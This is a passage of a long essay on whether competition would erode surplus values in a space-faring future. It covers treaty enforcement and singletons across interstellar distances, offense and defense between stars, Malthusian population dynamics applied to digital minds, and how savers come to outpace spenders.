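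Assadi, who takes this analysis from the political scientist James Fearon, discusses several remedies. Each side could deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. More speculatively, the parties could jointly build robots, or "treaty bots", that enforce the terms whatever either side later wants. But each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for verifying that nuclear warheads had been dismantled. The code had to look honest to expert judges while letting a country pass off fake warheads as real, and the winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material.

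Many futurists expect advanced AI systems to coordinate easily by reading each other's code. Assadi is not convinced, because future systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

Assadi also considers the argument that wealth brings peace because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. He notes that this is a fact about people today and could change. An agent that valued every unit of resources equally would accept a gamble with a 60 percent chance of doubling its holdings and a 40 percent chance of losing them all, however rich it was, because its expected holdings would rise by 20 percent (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). Selection for growth could produce such agents, and a Malthusian regime would also remove the wealth on which the argument depends. The argument is therefore strongest before growth reaches its limits.

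In the interview, Assadi is more optimistic about promoting multilateral coordination than about promoting world government, partly because coordination would also reduce other risks, such as war.

### Rules that travel with the settlers

A government on Earth can send police after somebody breaks the law, but police sent between stars would arrive too late. Suppose a settlement ten light-years away starts copying itself without permission. The news takes ten years to reach Earth, and ships travelling at nearly the speed of light need at least ten more to reach the settlement. If the settlement doubles every year and has the resources to continue, it will have grown a millionfold by then. At a hundred light-years, the response takes two centuries, which is long enough for the settlement to fill a star system and launch new probes.

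Assadi says that a world government could assign property rights in space and take back territory from settlers who didn't pay taxes. He adds that it would first need a way to police space, and that he has little insight into how this would work. By Bostrom's definition, a government that controlled only Earth would stop being a singleton once independent colonies existed within reach.

The rules therefore have to be built into the probes before they leave home. Each probe could carry the same AI system, which would govern the new settlement and prevent violations there. Some writers on space governance have also suggested limiting every settlement to fewer resources than it would need to build the most dangerous weapons, with a stronger enforcer above them all. Neighboring settlements could enforce the limit instead, but a few of them might pool their resources to get around it. The decentralized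 singleton Bostrom describes would suit these distances better, since settlers who all carry the same code don't need instructions from home.

Strong defenses would make enforcement harder. A settlement that could hold its star against invaders with few resources could also hold it against a singleton trying to enforce its rules. Locusts could use the same defenses that protect peaceful lineages, so the singleton would have to keep locusts out of the probes from the start.

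### Whether built-in rules would last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could make institutions extremely stable. With AGI, an institution could store even complex values digitally, preserve them through error correction, and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster destroyed them all. In their view, only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then disrupt the institution. Assadi adds that AI officials would not have to die and be replaced by successors who disagreed with them. If the officials' goals drifted anyway, it might be possible to restore an earlier version.

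A frontier expanding at light speed would take 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies within its range. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an institution would need an annual risk of collapse no higher than about one in 43 billion. Error correction might protect stored data that well, but nothing in political history suggests that a government could last as long.

The exception for intelligent action also matters a lot, because the settlements would be full of intelligent agents, and some of them would gain by interpreting a rule in a new way. Assadi says in the interview that many Bibles survive, but that it's not clear whether people practice the Bible's values. If an AI both stored the rules and applied them, practice would follow the text more closely, provided the AI's interpretation did not drift.

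Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century, partly because its decisions could last for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), he says the claim that decisions could last this long is one of the weakest steps in his argument, and he calls his main account of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### The early contest for the Sun

If rules are hard to add later, whoever wins the competition for the solar system may write them. The Sun contains 99.8 percent of the system's mass and produces nearly all its energy. The usual proposal for collecting that energy is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines could mine asteroids to build the first collectors, then use the power from those to build more, so the swarm would grow exponentially.

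By one estimate from recent work on space governance, the first set of solar collectors would grow eightyfold in four years. A competitor starting four years late would then have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion instead of $500 million. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade the latecomer's collectors. Current law may not forbid any of this. A single government or company could therefore end up with most of the Sun's energy before anyone had agreed on what a singleton should do.

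One critic of this scenario agreed that a one-year lead would be decisive, but argued that every faction with the technology would therefore start at once. Another pointed out that most of the technology does not exist yet and that nobody could develop it in secret. Both objections are reasonable and make a secret takeover less likely. But the faster the growth, the larger the advantage from a given lead. If the collectors doubled every month, a competitor with a one-year lead would have about 4,000 times as many as the second.

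Some people in space governance want countries to agree soon on inclusive rules for asteroid mining and solar power in space, because they expect those rules to become the basis for rules on a Dyson swarm. This seems worth doing even if the forecasts are wrong by decades.

### Attack and defense between the stars

Assadi's remaining condition would not require an agreement. He compares it to the position of the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers whom the ocean protected from farming societies until ships could cross it. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from each other, but the inhabitants of each group would still have to deal with one another. Until then, a settlement's safety depends on whether it can defend itself with few resources, and Assadi says he has no strong view about that.

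In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident defenders have the advantage in space, and that their confidence surprises him. Greenblatt, who thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage, argues mainly from distance. An attacker has to bring everything across light-years, while a defender can use the resources of a whole star system. Distance also makes aiming difficult. A laser beam fired from one light-year away reaches the target's location two years after the light used to locate the target left it, and by then a small habitat that keeps changing course at random will have moved.

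Very large structures cannot dodge like this, and they may be the most efficient way to use a star. Defenders might have to do without them, in which case the weapons would be cheap but the lost production would not. Planets are also easy to hit. A one-kilogram projectile at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT. (An attacking ship at that speed has the same problem with any one-kilogram rock in its path.)

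Defenders would get little warning of an attack that travels at nearly the speed of light. A fleet that crosses a hundred light-years at 99 percent of light speed arrives only about a year after the light from its launch. *Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern that Assadi's interviewer mentions, argues that attackers have the advantage. Victims may not know who fired at them, so they cannot threaten to retaliate, and everybody has a reason to strike first.

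A settlement could instead threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. Assadi imagines states that leave one another alone because each owns a bomb that could blow up the entire world. Such a threat should deter a paperclip maximizer, which wants the matter intact, though it might not deter a locust, which would lose some fuel but might not care that the matter was burned.

Weapons that set off chain reactions are more worrying. People have speculated about triggering vacuum decay, making stars explode, or turning stars into black holes. Ord points out that if there were 100 billion settled systems, civilization would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, we should expect about a hundred cases per century, and defenses are useless against even one.

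If vacuum decay is possible, government or coordination is needed even where defense has a strong advantage. Something like Deudney's system of separate authorities would have to cover every settlement able to cause vacuum decay. If vacuum decay is impossible and defense takes few resources, much lighter rules might be enough. Settlers could keep what they reached first, and patient lineages of the kind Shulman described could get almost as much as ruthless ones.

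### What limiting competition could cost

A badly run country faces pressures that a badly run singleton would escape. Bostrom says that other states may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and successful neighbors may inspire reform. Assadi cites Caplan's warning that the rulers of a global totalitarian state could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. In the interview he adds that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its leaders could see that other countries were doing better. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. This would provide new ideas and examples, but no outside power could step in if the singleton turned bad.

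The digital stability that makes rules enforceable also makes this danger worse. Within a decade or two, people might write a constitution that would last billions of years, while they still understood little about consciousness or what makes a life good. Any serious mistake in the constitution would be as well protected as the rest of it. A long period of reflection before the first launch would help, but somebody would have to prevent early launches.

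Suppressing new agents does moral harm even if the authority means well. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least for locust-like values, despite the many risks. Suppose that one new mind in a million is dangerous, and that a test correctly classifies 99 percent of both dangerous and harmless minds. Out of a billion new minds, the test would wrongly reject about ten million harmless ones and miss ten of the thousand dangerous ones, which could then found lineages of locusts.

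Instead of screening agents for their values, an authority could punish actions, such as secret copying or hoarding hardware, and leave agents free to value what they like. That is much closer to how liberal states treat people today. It could work near home, where police can arrive before a lawbreaker has doubled many times. Prevention is the only option for a probe on its way to another star, so strict screening makes the most sense for the few agents that leave.

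Creating a singleton is itself dangerous, especially if one country tries to impose it on powerful rivals, so Assadi urges great caution. He also doubts that today's decisions can do much about the problem, because the people most worried about it tend to believe that competition shapes history more than decisions do. However, if a few early movers could set the rules for the solar system, decisions made before then would matter more than usual.

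### Unrestrained aliens

A singleton could end competition among humanity's descendants and still meet an alien civilization that had never limited its own competition. Finnveden has pointed out that the problem returns at each such meeting. Assadi mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside to keep his paper short.

A civilization that restrained its expansion would lose little territory to aliens that started far away, though rivals from its own solar system would be a far greater threat. If two civilizations a billion light-years apart both expand at nearly the speed of light, they meet halfway, ignoring the expansion of space. If one of them first spends a million years agreeing on its rules, the border moves half a million light-years toward its home, or 0.1 percent of the distance it would have covered. If it starts on time but travels 1 percent slower, it loses about 0.5 percent.

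Once the two frontiers meet, the result depends on whether either side can take territory from the other. If defense takes few resources, the restrained civilization can keep nearly everything it has settled. If attack is easy, it could turn its surplus into weapons, but it might learn of the threat too late. To guard against that, it would have to arm its frontier long in advance, perhaps for billions of years, against enemies who might not exist. A singleton could concentrate its weapons on that frontier, whereas rival human lineages would also have to arm against each other.

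A civilization that restrained competition might have worse technology than aliens with a long history of war, who would have had strong reasons to invent better weapons. But hundreds of millions of years may be enough time for both to discover everything useful that physics allows, in which case the restrained civilization would be behind only if its rulers had stopped people from learning it.

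## Would digital populations grow until the surplus is gone?

The fear of losing the surplus depends on Malthus's claim that population keeps growing until income falls to subsistence. Economists have tested this claim on the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when most people farmed and good land was limited. Their results partly support Malthus, but the process was slow and left more surplus than his examples suggest. Digital agents could multiply much faster than farmers. The surplus they left would depend largely on who decided how many copies to run and who owned the energy and matter.

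### Technology and population before 1500

If Malthus was right, a farming society with better technology should have ended up with more people and about the same income per head. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this prediction with data from around the world.

The prediction comes from their model, in which output per worker is (AX/L)<sup>α</sup>, where A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers and α is between 0 and 1. For simplicity, each child has one parent. Adults spend a fixed fraction γ of their income y on children, and each child costs ρ, so an adult raises γy/ρ children. The population is steady when every adult raises one child, which happens at an income of ρ/γ.

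Technology does not appear in that expression. If adults spend a quarter of their income on children and a child costs 5 units, the population is steady at an income of 20, however good the farming is. Better farming raises income above 20 for a while, but adults then raise more than one child each, and the extra workers bring income back down. If A doubles, the population eventually doubles.

Nobody measured technology in 1500, so Ashraf and Galor estimated it from the number of years since people in each country took up farming. Early farmers had more time to develop writing, metalworking and cities. Ashraf and Galor adjusted for differences in land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, 1 percent more years of farming went with 1.34 percent more people per square kilometer and only 0.16 percent more income per head. At those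 rates, a country that had farmed for twice as long would have been about 2.5 times as densely populated and 12 percent richer. The income difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the margin of error also allows a gain of about a third. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

Some other advantage might have caused both early farming and dense population. To check this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of prehistoric wild plant and animal species in each region that were suitable for domestication. These species influenced when farming began, but probably had little separate effect on population thousands of years later. The estimated effect on density rose to 2.08 percent for each additional 1 percent of time since farming began. Too few countries had income figures for a similar check on income.

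### How good the figures are

Most of the population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones themselves wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They had no useful records for Afghanistan before the twentieth century, so they gave it half the population of Iran in every earlier year. For many places they gave only regional totals, which Ashraf and Galor divided among modern countries by assuming an equal density across each region. Ashraf and Galor got the figures for about three-quarters of their countries in the Americas this way.

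A more serious problem is that McEvedy and Jones sometimes estimated a population from the kind of economy they thought a place had. If they gave early farming regions large populations because they believed advanced farming supports many people, the test's result partly reflects that belief. The check with wild species does not solve this, since the regions rich in those species are also where farming began early.

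The income figures have a similar weakness. They come from the economist Angus Maddison. According to Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, he set a number of them at or near $400 a year in 1990 prices, roughly bare subsistence. Anyone who assumes that nearly everybody was equally poor will find that technology did not make people richer. Ashraf and Galor knew of this concern and report that their results held in several versions of the analysis designed to address it. But historians have since built much better estimates from tax records, farm accounts and parish registers.

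In these newer estimates, output per head varies widely between places and periods. In the eleventh century, the region around Kaifeng, then China's capital, had more than twice Britain's output per head. After the Black Death killed about half the people in much of Europe, the survivors became richer. In most countries the gain disappeared as the population recovered, but Britain and the Netherlands stayed richer. In the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, population grew by 0.40 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1840s while farmland grew by only 0.06 percent, and output per head fell by nearly 30 percent.

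Britain's population nearly tripled between the 1450s and the 1640s, and people kept their incomes up by working much more. Output per head fell by only about 6 percent, but on Broadberry and Zhai's figures, days of work per person rose by about 60 percent, so output per day of work fell by roughly 40 percent. This suggests that Malthusian pressure was real even in Britain, which looks like the clearest exception and was one of the most successful economies of the time. It also suggests that people can lose leisure even when income figures stay flat.

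### A slow force

English wages show the same pressure. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) compares wages with population from 1250 to 1870. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600.

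Yet after a plague, more than a century passed before the population had made up half of its loss. Doubling real income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points per decade. Several generations could therefore live well above subsistence before population growth used up the gain.

Slow reproduction also means that steady progress can keep incomes up indefinitely. *The Malthus delusion* (Persson 2008) describes a model in which technology never stops improving and the economy settles at an income above subsistence while the population grows. The English estimates indicate the size of this effect. If productivity rises by 2 percent a decade, about the English rate between 1600 and 1800, and each additional 1 percent of workers lowers wages by 0.7 percent, wages hold steady when the population grows by 2.9 percent a decade. If population growth responds to income as weakly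 as it did in England, it reaches that rate only when income is some 40 to 90 percent above the level at which the population would stop growing.

Persson also points out that estimates of average income in the Roman Empire range from about two to five times the bare minimum, and that average income in England in 1688 was about three and a half times that minimum. This is good evidence that pre-industrial societies had a surplus, but it doesn't refute Malthus, because a population can stop growing at an income well above what people need to survive. In western Europe, for example, couples married late when times were hard, so population growth stopped before people were starving.

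In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2025) responds to readers who often use Malthus to argue that any gains the Roman Empire brought ordinary people cannot matter, because population growth must soon have returned everyone to the same poverty. Devereaux grants that the logic is airtight, but says the premises were seldom quite right. New crops, trade, mills or fairer government could create what he calls "headroom", which a society might take centuries to fill. Often a plague, an invasion or another invention came first. World population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, so humanity as a whole never reached a stable ceiling.

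This answer is convincing for Rome, where the relevant period is a few centuries, but it would be much less reassuring for agents that can double every year. Headroom can also disappear suddenly. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modeled farmers who settle new land. Food is plentiful at first, sometimes for a long time, and birth and death rates stay constant. Then, in a short transition, hunger raises deaths and lowers births, and after that the scarcity is permanent. More land makes the good period longer but doesn't make the transition gentler. People would see few signs of the change until shortly before it came.

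### Comforts that do not feed anyone

Extra food lets a population grow, but many other good things do not. Devereaux compares two families who both get 3,000 calories per person a day. One has a tiled roof, decent pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has a mud hut and a well. Under Malthus's theory, they are equally poor.

*If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu, 2015) models this difference. It calls goods that mainly help people have surviving children "bread" and goods that mainly please them "flowers". If someone finds a quicker way to grow flowers, population growth still holds each person's bread at the level where births equal deaths, but nothing similar limits flowers, so everyone is permanently better off. A quicker way to make bread leaves people worse off in the long run, because more people share the same land and each eats about as much as before but has fewer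 flowers. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar model, in which food limits the population while a second good raises living standards.

Flowers resemble what someone with surplus values would buy, so Wu's model seems to imply that these values can survive scarcity. But living standards did not rise steadily over thousands of years, even as people got better at making pleasant things, and Wu explains this by selection between groups. People from places with plenty of bread and few flowers migrate and conquer, taking their technologies and customs with them. In his simulations, a very small bias of this kind was enough to cancel a strong tendency for living standards to grow.

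Wu's explanation holds only if incomes stagnated over the long run, and the newer income estimates make that less certain, at least for northwestern Europe. If he is right, though, food shortage alone did not remove luxuries from pre-industrial life, and competition between groups was needed to remove them.

Luxuries such as flowers also persisted among humans because a family could not easily turn them into children. Some luxuries even helped people reproduce, since a person who refused to spend on finery might have had more to eat but less chance of marrying. Neither reason would apply to digital agents, because the hardware that plays music for one agent can run part of another, and an agent needs no mate to make a copy.

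### Whether scarcity changed people's values

The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Malthusian England changed its people as well as limiting their numbers. He inferred from wills from around 1600 that the richest men left roughly twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few rich positions for these children, so many became smaller-scale farmers, craftsmen or laborers. Clark thinks they brought their parents' patience, diligence and respect for learning with them, passed on through upbringing or genes. He cites falling interest rates as evidence, since patient people will lend at lower rates.

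Oded Galor and Omer Moav published a theoretical model with a similar pattern in 2002. In it, some parents care more about how well their children do, and others about how many they have. The first kind invest in their children's skills, and those children earn more. While society is poor, higher earners can afford to raise more children, so this kind of family spreads. That speeds up technological progress, which eventually makes society richer. Once almost anyone can afford a large family, the parents who want many children gain the advantage.

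Both accounts describe selection on values under scarcity, but the values that spread, patience and care for one's children, are not especially ruthless. They spread because they raised income, and higher income meant more surviving children. The Galor and Moav model implies that the same preference can become more common under scarcity and less common in times of plenty.

The evidence for such changes is much weaker than the evidence that population growth held down wages. Richer Englishmen may well have left more children, but nobody can measure how patient people were in 1600, and interest rates also depend on courts, banks and the risk of losing property. The economist Deirdre McCloskey objected that children only partly resemble their parents, so an inherited advantage fades within a few generations. If half of it passes to each generation, only 3 percent is left after five. Clark has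 since argued that families pass on about three-quarters of their underlying social status, which would leave 24 percent. But that figure measures status, which families can pass on through money and connections without any change in values.

Persson has a broader objection to the family of theories that includes the Galor and Moav model. These theories say that parents began having fewer, better-educated children when technological change began to reward skills. But skilled workers already earned considerably more than unskilled ones before industrialization. Persson also asks why parents who can plan ahead would have used extra income to have more children, making their descendants poorer. He also thinks that too little time has passed since the pre-industrial era for evolution to have changed people's capacity for rational choice.

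Scarcity plausibly changed some English values a little, but human history contains no clear case of Malthusian selection removing surplus values from a population.

### Falling birth rates

The best reason to think that populations need not fill their limits is that birth rates eventually fell as people became rich. Income per head has risen about tenfold in two centuries, and people could have used this wealth to raise enormous families, but they did so only briefly. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and population grows rapidly, then birth rates fall too and growth slows. Devereaux notes that Malthus was writing near the start of this process in Britain and mistook an unusual burst of growth for a permanent rate. The same transition has since happened in almost every society that became wealthier and more educated, often faster in those that became rich later. He expects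 world population to peak at about 10.5 billion later this century, a number that farmers could already feed.

These parents had fewer children because they preferred to spend their money and time on other things, including more education for each child, not because of hunger or a world government. A population can therefore stay below its limit for generations without enforcement.

Hanson expects high-fertility groups to reverse this. How soon they could do so depends on how strongly people inherit family size. In rich countries, demographers typically find a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the size of the family people grew up in and the number of children they have. Twin studies often find a larger role for genes, but their estimates differ greatly between countries and generations.

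Even a weak correlation between parents' and children's family sizes has some effect, because large families supply more of the next generation. Suppose couples have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. The average child then grows up in a family with 2.6 children. If people have 0.15 more children for each additional sibling they grew up with, the next generation will have about 0.15 more children per couple than if all families had been the same size. If this gain lasted and recurred each generation, birth rates would return to replacement level, about 2.1 children per couple, in three or four generations.

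That is a fairly short time by historical standards, but both conditions are doubtful. Some of the resemblance comes from family circumstances that soon change. Other influences have also been much stronger. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half today, a fall of more than one child per generation.

Closed religious groups can pass on the habit of having large families much more reliably than the general population can, so they are better evidence for Hanson, but they have to keep their members. A group whose couples have six surviving children triples each generation if everybody stays. If half the children leave and adopt their neighbors' habits, it grows by only half, and if two-thirds leave, it does not grow at all. I expect some of these groups to become much larger over the coming centuries, but nobody can be sure they will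 keep the same habits as they grow.

### What carries over to digital agents

Exact copying would largely eliminate unreliable inheritance, and many of the reasons for small families would also disappear. A human child needs about twenty years of care and schooling and rarely repays its parents, while whoever runs a digital copy may collect its earnings from the start.

Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building hardware for digital minds as long as the minds' output covers its cost. Suppose a machine costs 100 units, lasts four years and uses energy costing 5 units a year. Leaving interest aside, the mind it runs costs 30 units a year. If each mind earns 40 units a year, a firm gains 10 a year by adding one. Firms keep adding minds until there are so many that each earns only 30. The population can grow this way even if nobody wants descendants. Even a firm that would prefer a world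 with fewer minds has a reason to add one, because one more machine makes the firm richer and hardly changes the total.

Digital populations would also respond to extra income far faster than English farmers did. Suppose that doubling their income raises their growth rate by 50 percentage points a year, and that their civilization has expanded at constant speed for a thousand years, so its resources grow by 0.3 percent a year. Income would then settle only about 0.4 percent above the level at which the population stops growing, by the same calculation as in Persson's model. Fast copying would therefore remove nearly all of the comfortable surplus that slow progress supported for humans, whose births responded only weakly to income.

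The escape from Malthusian conditions after 1760 may not last either. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land. Steam engines ran on coal, whereas earlier farmers and craftsmen had depended on crops, wood and animals, which all need land. By 1860, population pressure on wages had become so weak that a shock to the population would have taken several hundred years to fade by half. Near physical limits, the scarce inputs would be energy and matter themselves, which an economy cannot replace with anything else.

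A digital mind with money to spare can buy more hardware to think faster instead of copying itself, and so live more years of experience in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom say that the gains would be nearly proportional to spending at first, and that further speed would become more expensive only as the technology approached its limits. Buying speed is perhaps the closest digital equivalent to having a few well-educated children. A rich mind might prefer a thousand years of experience to a thousand copies. But its decision not to copy itself would not raise wages if other firms could fill the same jobs with cheaper workers.

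### Who decides how many copies run

So far, companies decide how many copies of an AI system run, based on what customers will pay for. If that continues, a system's own wish to multiply will have little effect on its numbers. Companies might delete older minds as soon as a better version appeared, because the new version could earn more on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this could create vast numbers of minds with very short lives. The population could stay the same size while its values changed completely, in whatever direction owners found profitable.

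The surplus depends heavily on whether owners or agents decide how many copies to run. In a hypothetical star system, digital workers build and tend solar collectors. One unit of output is the energy and hardware needed to run one copy for a year. N copies produce 2,000√N units, so each additional copy adds less than the one before because it has to use a worse site.

If competing owners hold the sites and hire the copies as workers, they add copies until the last one produces only what it costs to run. That happens at one million copies, when another copy would add only 1 unit, the same as its running cost. Total output is then two million units. Competition among the copies keeps each one's pay at 1 unit, so together they receive one million. The owners keep the other million as rent (income from owning something scarce).

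Now suppose that the workers own the star system in common, share its output equally, and let anyone make a copy with the same rights. At one million copies, each receives 2 units, enough to support itself and another copy. Whoever makes the copy gains a companion or an ally, while everyone's share of the output shrinks slightly. Copying continues until four million agents produce four million units and need all of them to stay alive. Persson argues more generally that excessive population growth is mostly a problem where parents bear only part of the burden that their children place on society.

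A third possibility is that one firm owns the only mind able to do the work and charges site owners a yearly fee for each copy. The firm earns the most by setting the fee at 1 unit, which doubles the cost of a copy. Site owners then run only 250,000 copies, and they and the firm share the surplus.

| Arrangement | Copies | Output | Running costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share output and copy freely | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 0 |
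| Competing owners hire copies | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One firm licenses the only suitable mind | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |

Models of past economies differ in the same way. Ashraf and Galor assume that each worker receives the average output, so their model has no landlords, and population grows until people have only what they need to maintain their numbers. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that workers receive only what the last worker adds to output and landowners receive the rest. They calculate from the response of English wages to the Black Death that land's share of output was about 46 percent. That is close to the half in my example, but it depends on how easily farmers could use labor in place of land. With a different standard assumption, the share would be 70 percent.

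In the star system, workers are poor both because there are so many of them and because owners take so much. Persson sees a contradiction in explaining the poverty of pre-industrial workers in both ways. The two explanations are compatible in this case because the number of workers drives pay down to 1 unit, and the owners receive everything above that. If a new kind of collector doubles what any given number of copies can produce, owners will run four million copies and collect four million units in rent, four times the earlier surplus. Each worker will still receive 1 unit, so an observer who looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that the surplus was gone.

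### Keeping and sharing the rent

Suppose a hundred owners split the million units of rent in the original example equally. Each receives 10,000 units a year, ten thousand times what a worker lives on. An owner who loves music can spend heavily on it without losing the site, as long as property is secure and savers do not gradually buy out spenders.

Owners could also use up their rent by copying themselves. If one of the hundred owners doubles in number every year and divides its income among all its copies, the copies will reach subsistence before the fourteenth year, while the other ninety-nine owners will be as rich as before. Secure ownership therefore confines this kind of poverty to the lineages that choose it. English landed families faced a milder version of the problem and often left most of the estate to the eldest son. A digital owner could similarly let only one copy at a time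 hold its property.

If a government shared the rent more widely by paying every agent an equal dividend, anyone could collect another dividend by making a copy, and the population would grow toward four million again. Shulman and Bostrom say that under Malthusian growth, claims to such payments would be "effectively insatiable". The government could avoid this by giving each existing agent a fixed share, which the agent would have to divide with any copies it made. Humans could receive shares in the same way, which would let them live comfortably even if their labor were worth less than their food.

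Without such a policy, the use of the surplus depends mostly on the values of a hundred owners, who might have little in common with the million workers. Devereaux observes that elites in farming societies mostly used the labor of people not needed on farms for wars, monuments and luxuries, but some also built baths and aqueducts that the urban poor could use. In the star system too, a little generosity would help many workers. If every worker spent 1 percent of its running time on something it enjoyed, the million workers together would need an extra 10,000 units a year, the income of a single owner.

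## Does slower growth strengthen or weaken selection?

An owner that spends resources on the pleasures of a million workers has slightly less to reinvest than an owner that spends nothing on them, so its share of total resources slowly falls. This would happen in a fast-growing economy too, just as a faster-dividing strain of bacteria gains share even when nutrients are unlimited. Near physical limits, however, a slow-growing lineage can lose resources it already had. If total resources grow by 2 percent a year, a lineage growing by 1 percent still has 2.7 times as much after a century. If the total is fixed, one lineage can gain resources only if others lose them.

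Lineages can gain share by saving or by displacing others. Owners who reinvest more come to own a larger share without taking anything from others. Displacement occurs when agents take over energy, matter or hardware that others were using. Slower growth can nearly halt selection through saving, but displacement can continue at full speed.

### Savers and spenders

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the need for labor has so far limited how far savers can pull ahead. Extra machines are worth less when there are too few workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. Full automation would remove this limit. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labor's share of income falls toward zero in every canonical model of sufficiently advanced automation. Almost all income would then come from wealth, and those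 who persistently saved more would keep pulling further ahead.

How quickly they did so would depend on growth. The following illustrative calculation assumes that property is secure, nobody earns wages, all owners get the same rate of return, and each saves a fixed share of its returns.

Suppose total wealth grows as t<sup>3</sup>, so its growth rate is 3/t. If owners on average save a share s of their returns, the rate of return r must satisfy sr = 3/t. The wealth of an owner who saves a share s<sub>i</sub> grows at the rate s<sub>i</sub>r, or 3s<sub>i</sub>/(st), so it is proportional to t<sup>3s<sub>i</sub>/s</sup>.

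If owners who save nearly everything hold most of the wealth, their wealth grows as t<sup>3</sup>, while the wealth of an owner who saves 90 percent as much grows as t<sup>2.7</sup>. The ratio between them therefore grows as t<sup>0.3</sup>, increasing about 126-fold between year 100 and year one billion. At a constant 2 percent growth rate, the same increase would take only about 2,400 years.

Total wealth grows by a factor of 10<sup>21</sup> in both cases, so the gap between these two owners is the same. If total wealth grows by a factor of G, the ratio of their wealth increases by a factor of G<sup>0.1</sup>, whether this takes a thousand years or a billion. Selection through saving therefore slows as growth slows, and it ends when growth ends.

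Physical limits also cap the total effect. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. If a civilization expanded from one star to all of them, the near-total saver would finish with 126 to 200 times as much wealth as the 90 percent saver. An owner who saved 99 percent as much as the near-total saver would finish with about 60 percent as much wealth, and one who saved half as much would finish with a thirty-billionth or less. Better technology would widen these gaps by making each star worth more, but small regular spending would still reduce final wealth surprisingly little.

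### Owners who spend their capital

These results depend on owners spending only out of their returns. Under cubic growth, returns fall toward zero, so an owner who spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year eventually spends more than it earns, however small the fraction.

Economic models often predict this kind of spending. In an example from *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), traders have logarithmic preferences, meaning that every doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. A trader who counts next year's satisfaction as β times this year's, where β is the discount factor, spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year. If β is 0.9999, the trader spends one part in ten thousand. Such a trader is extraordinarily patient by human standards, but it still eventually falls far behind an owner who spends nothing. The table gives the factor by which two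 kinds of spender fall behind such an owner if all three are equally rich in year 100.

| Year | Spends a tenth of its returns | Spends 0.01% of its wealth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 16 | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 1 billion | 126 | 10<sup>43,000</sup> |

The figures in the last column don't depend on growth, but growth determines when this owner starts getting poorer in absolute terms. If most wealth belongs to owners who spend almost nothing, returns fall to 0.01 percent around year 30,000, and from then on this owner uses up its capital. A digital trust could avoid this with one charter rule that limits spending to a share of returns.

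Falling returns also reduce the number of owners whose wealth keeps growing. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate stays constant, households divide into a group whose wealth dwindles and a group whose wealth grows forever. At a constant return of 2 percent, owners who spend 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percent of their wealth each year all grow richer indefinitely. If returns fall as 3/t, with t in years, their wealth begins to shrink around years 600, 300 and 200, respectively. Hayashi adds that when returns diminish as capital accumulates, all but the most patient households lose out.

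In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey guessed that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved a strong version of this for an economy that settles to zero growth. In their model, households own capital, earn wages and cannot borrow. In the long run, the return on capital, after wear and tear, equals the rate at which the most patient household discounts the future. That return is too low to persuade the other households to keep saving, so they spend their capital. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

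Earlier work by the economist Truman Bewley implies that if the impatient households could also borrow against their future wages, they would end up with nothing to consume. Full automation would threaten them more simply, because their wages might not cover the cost of staying alive.

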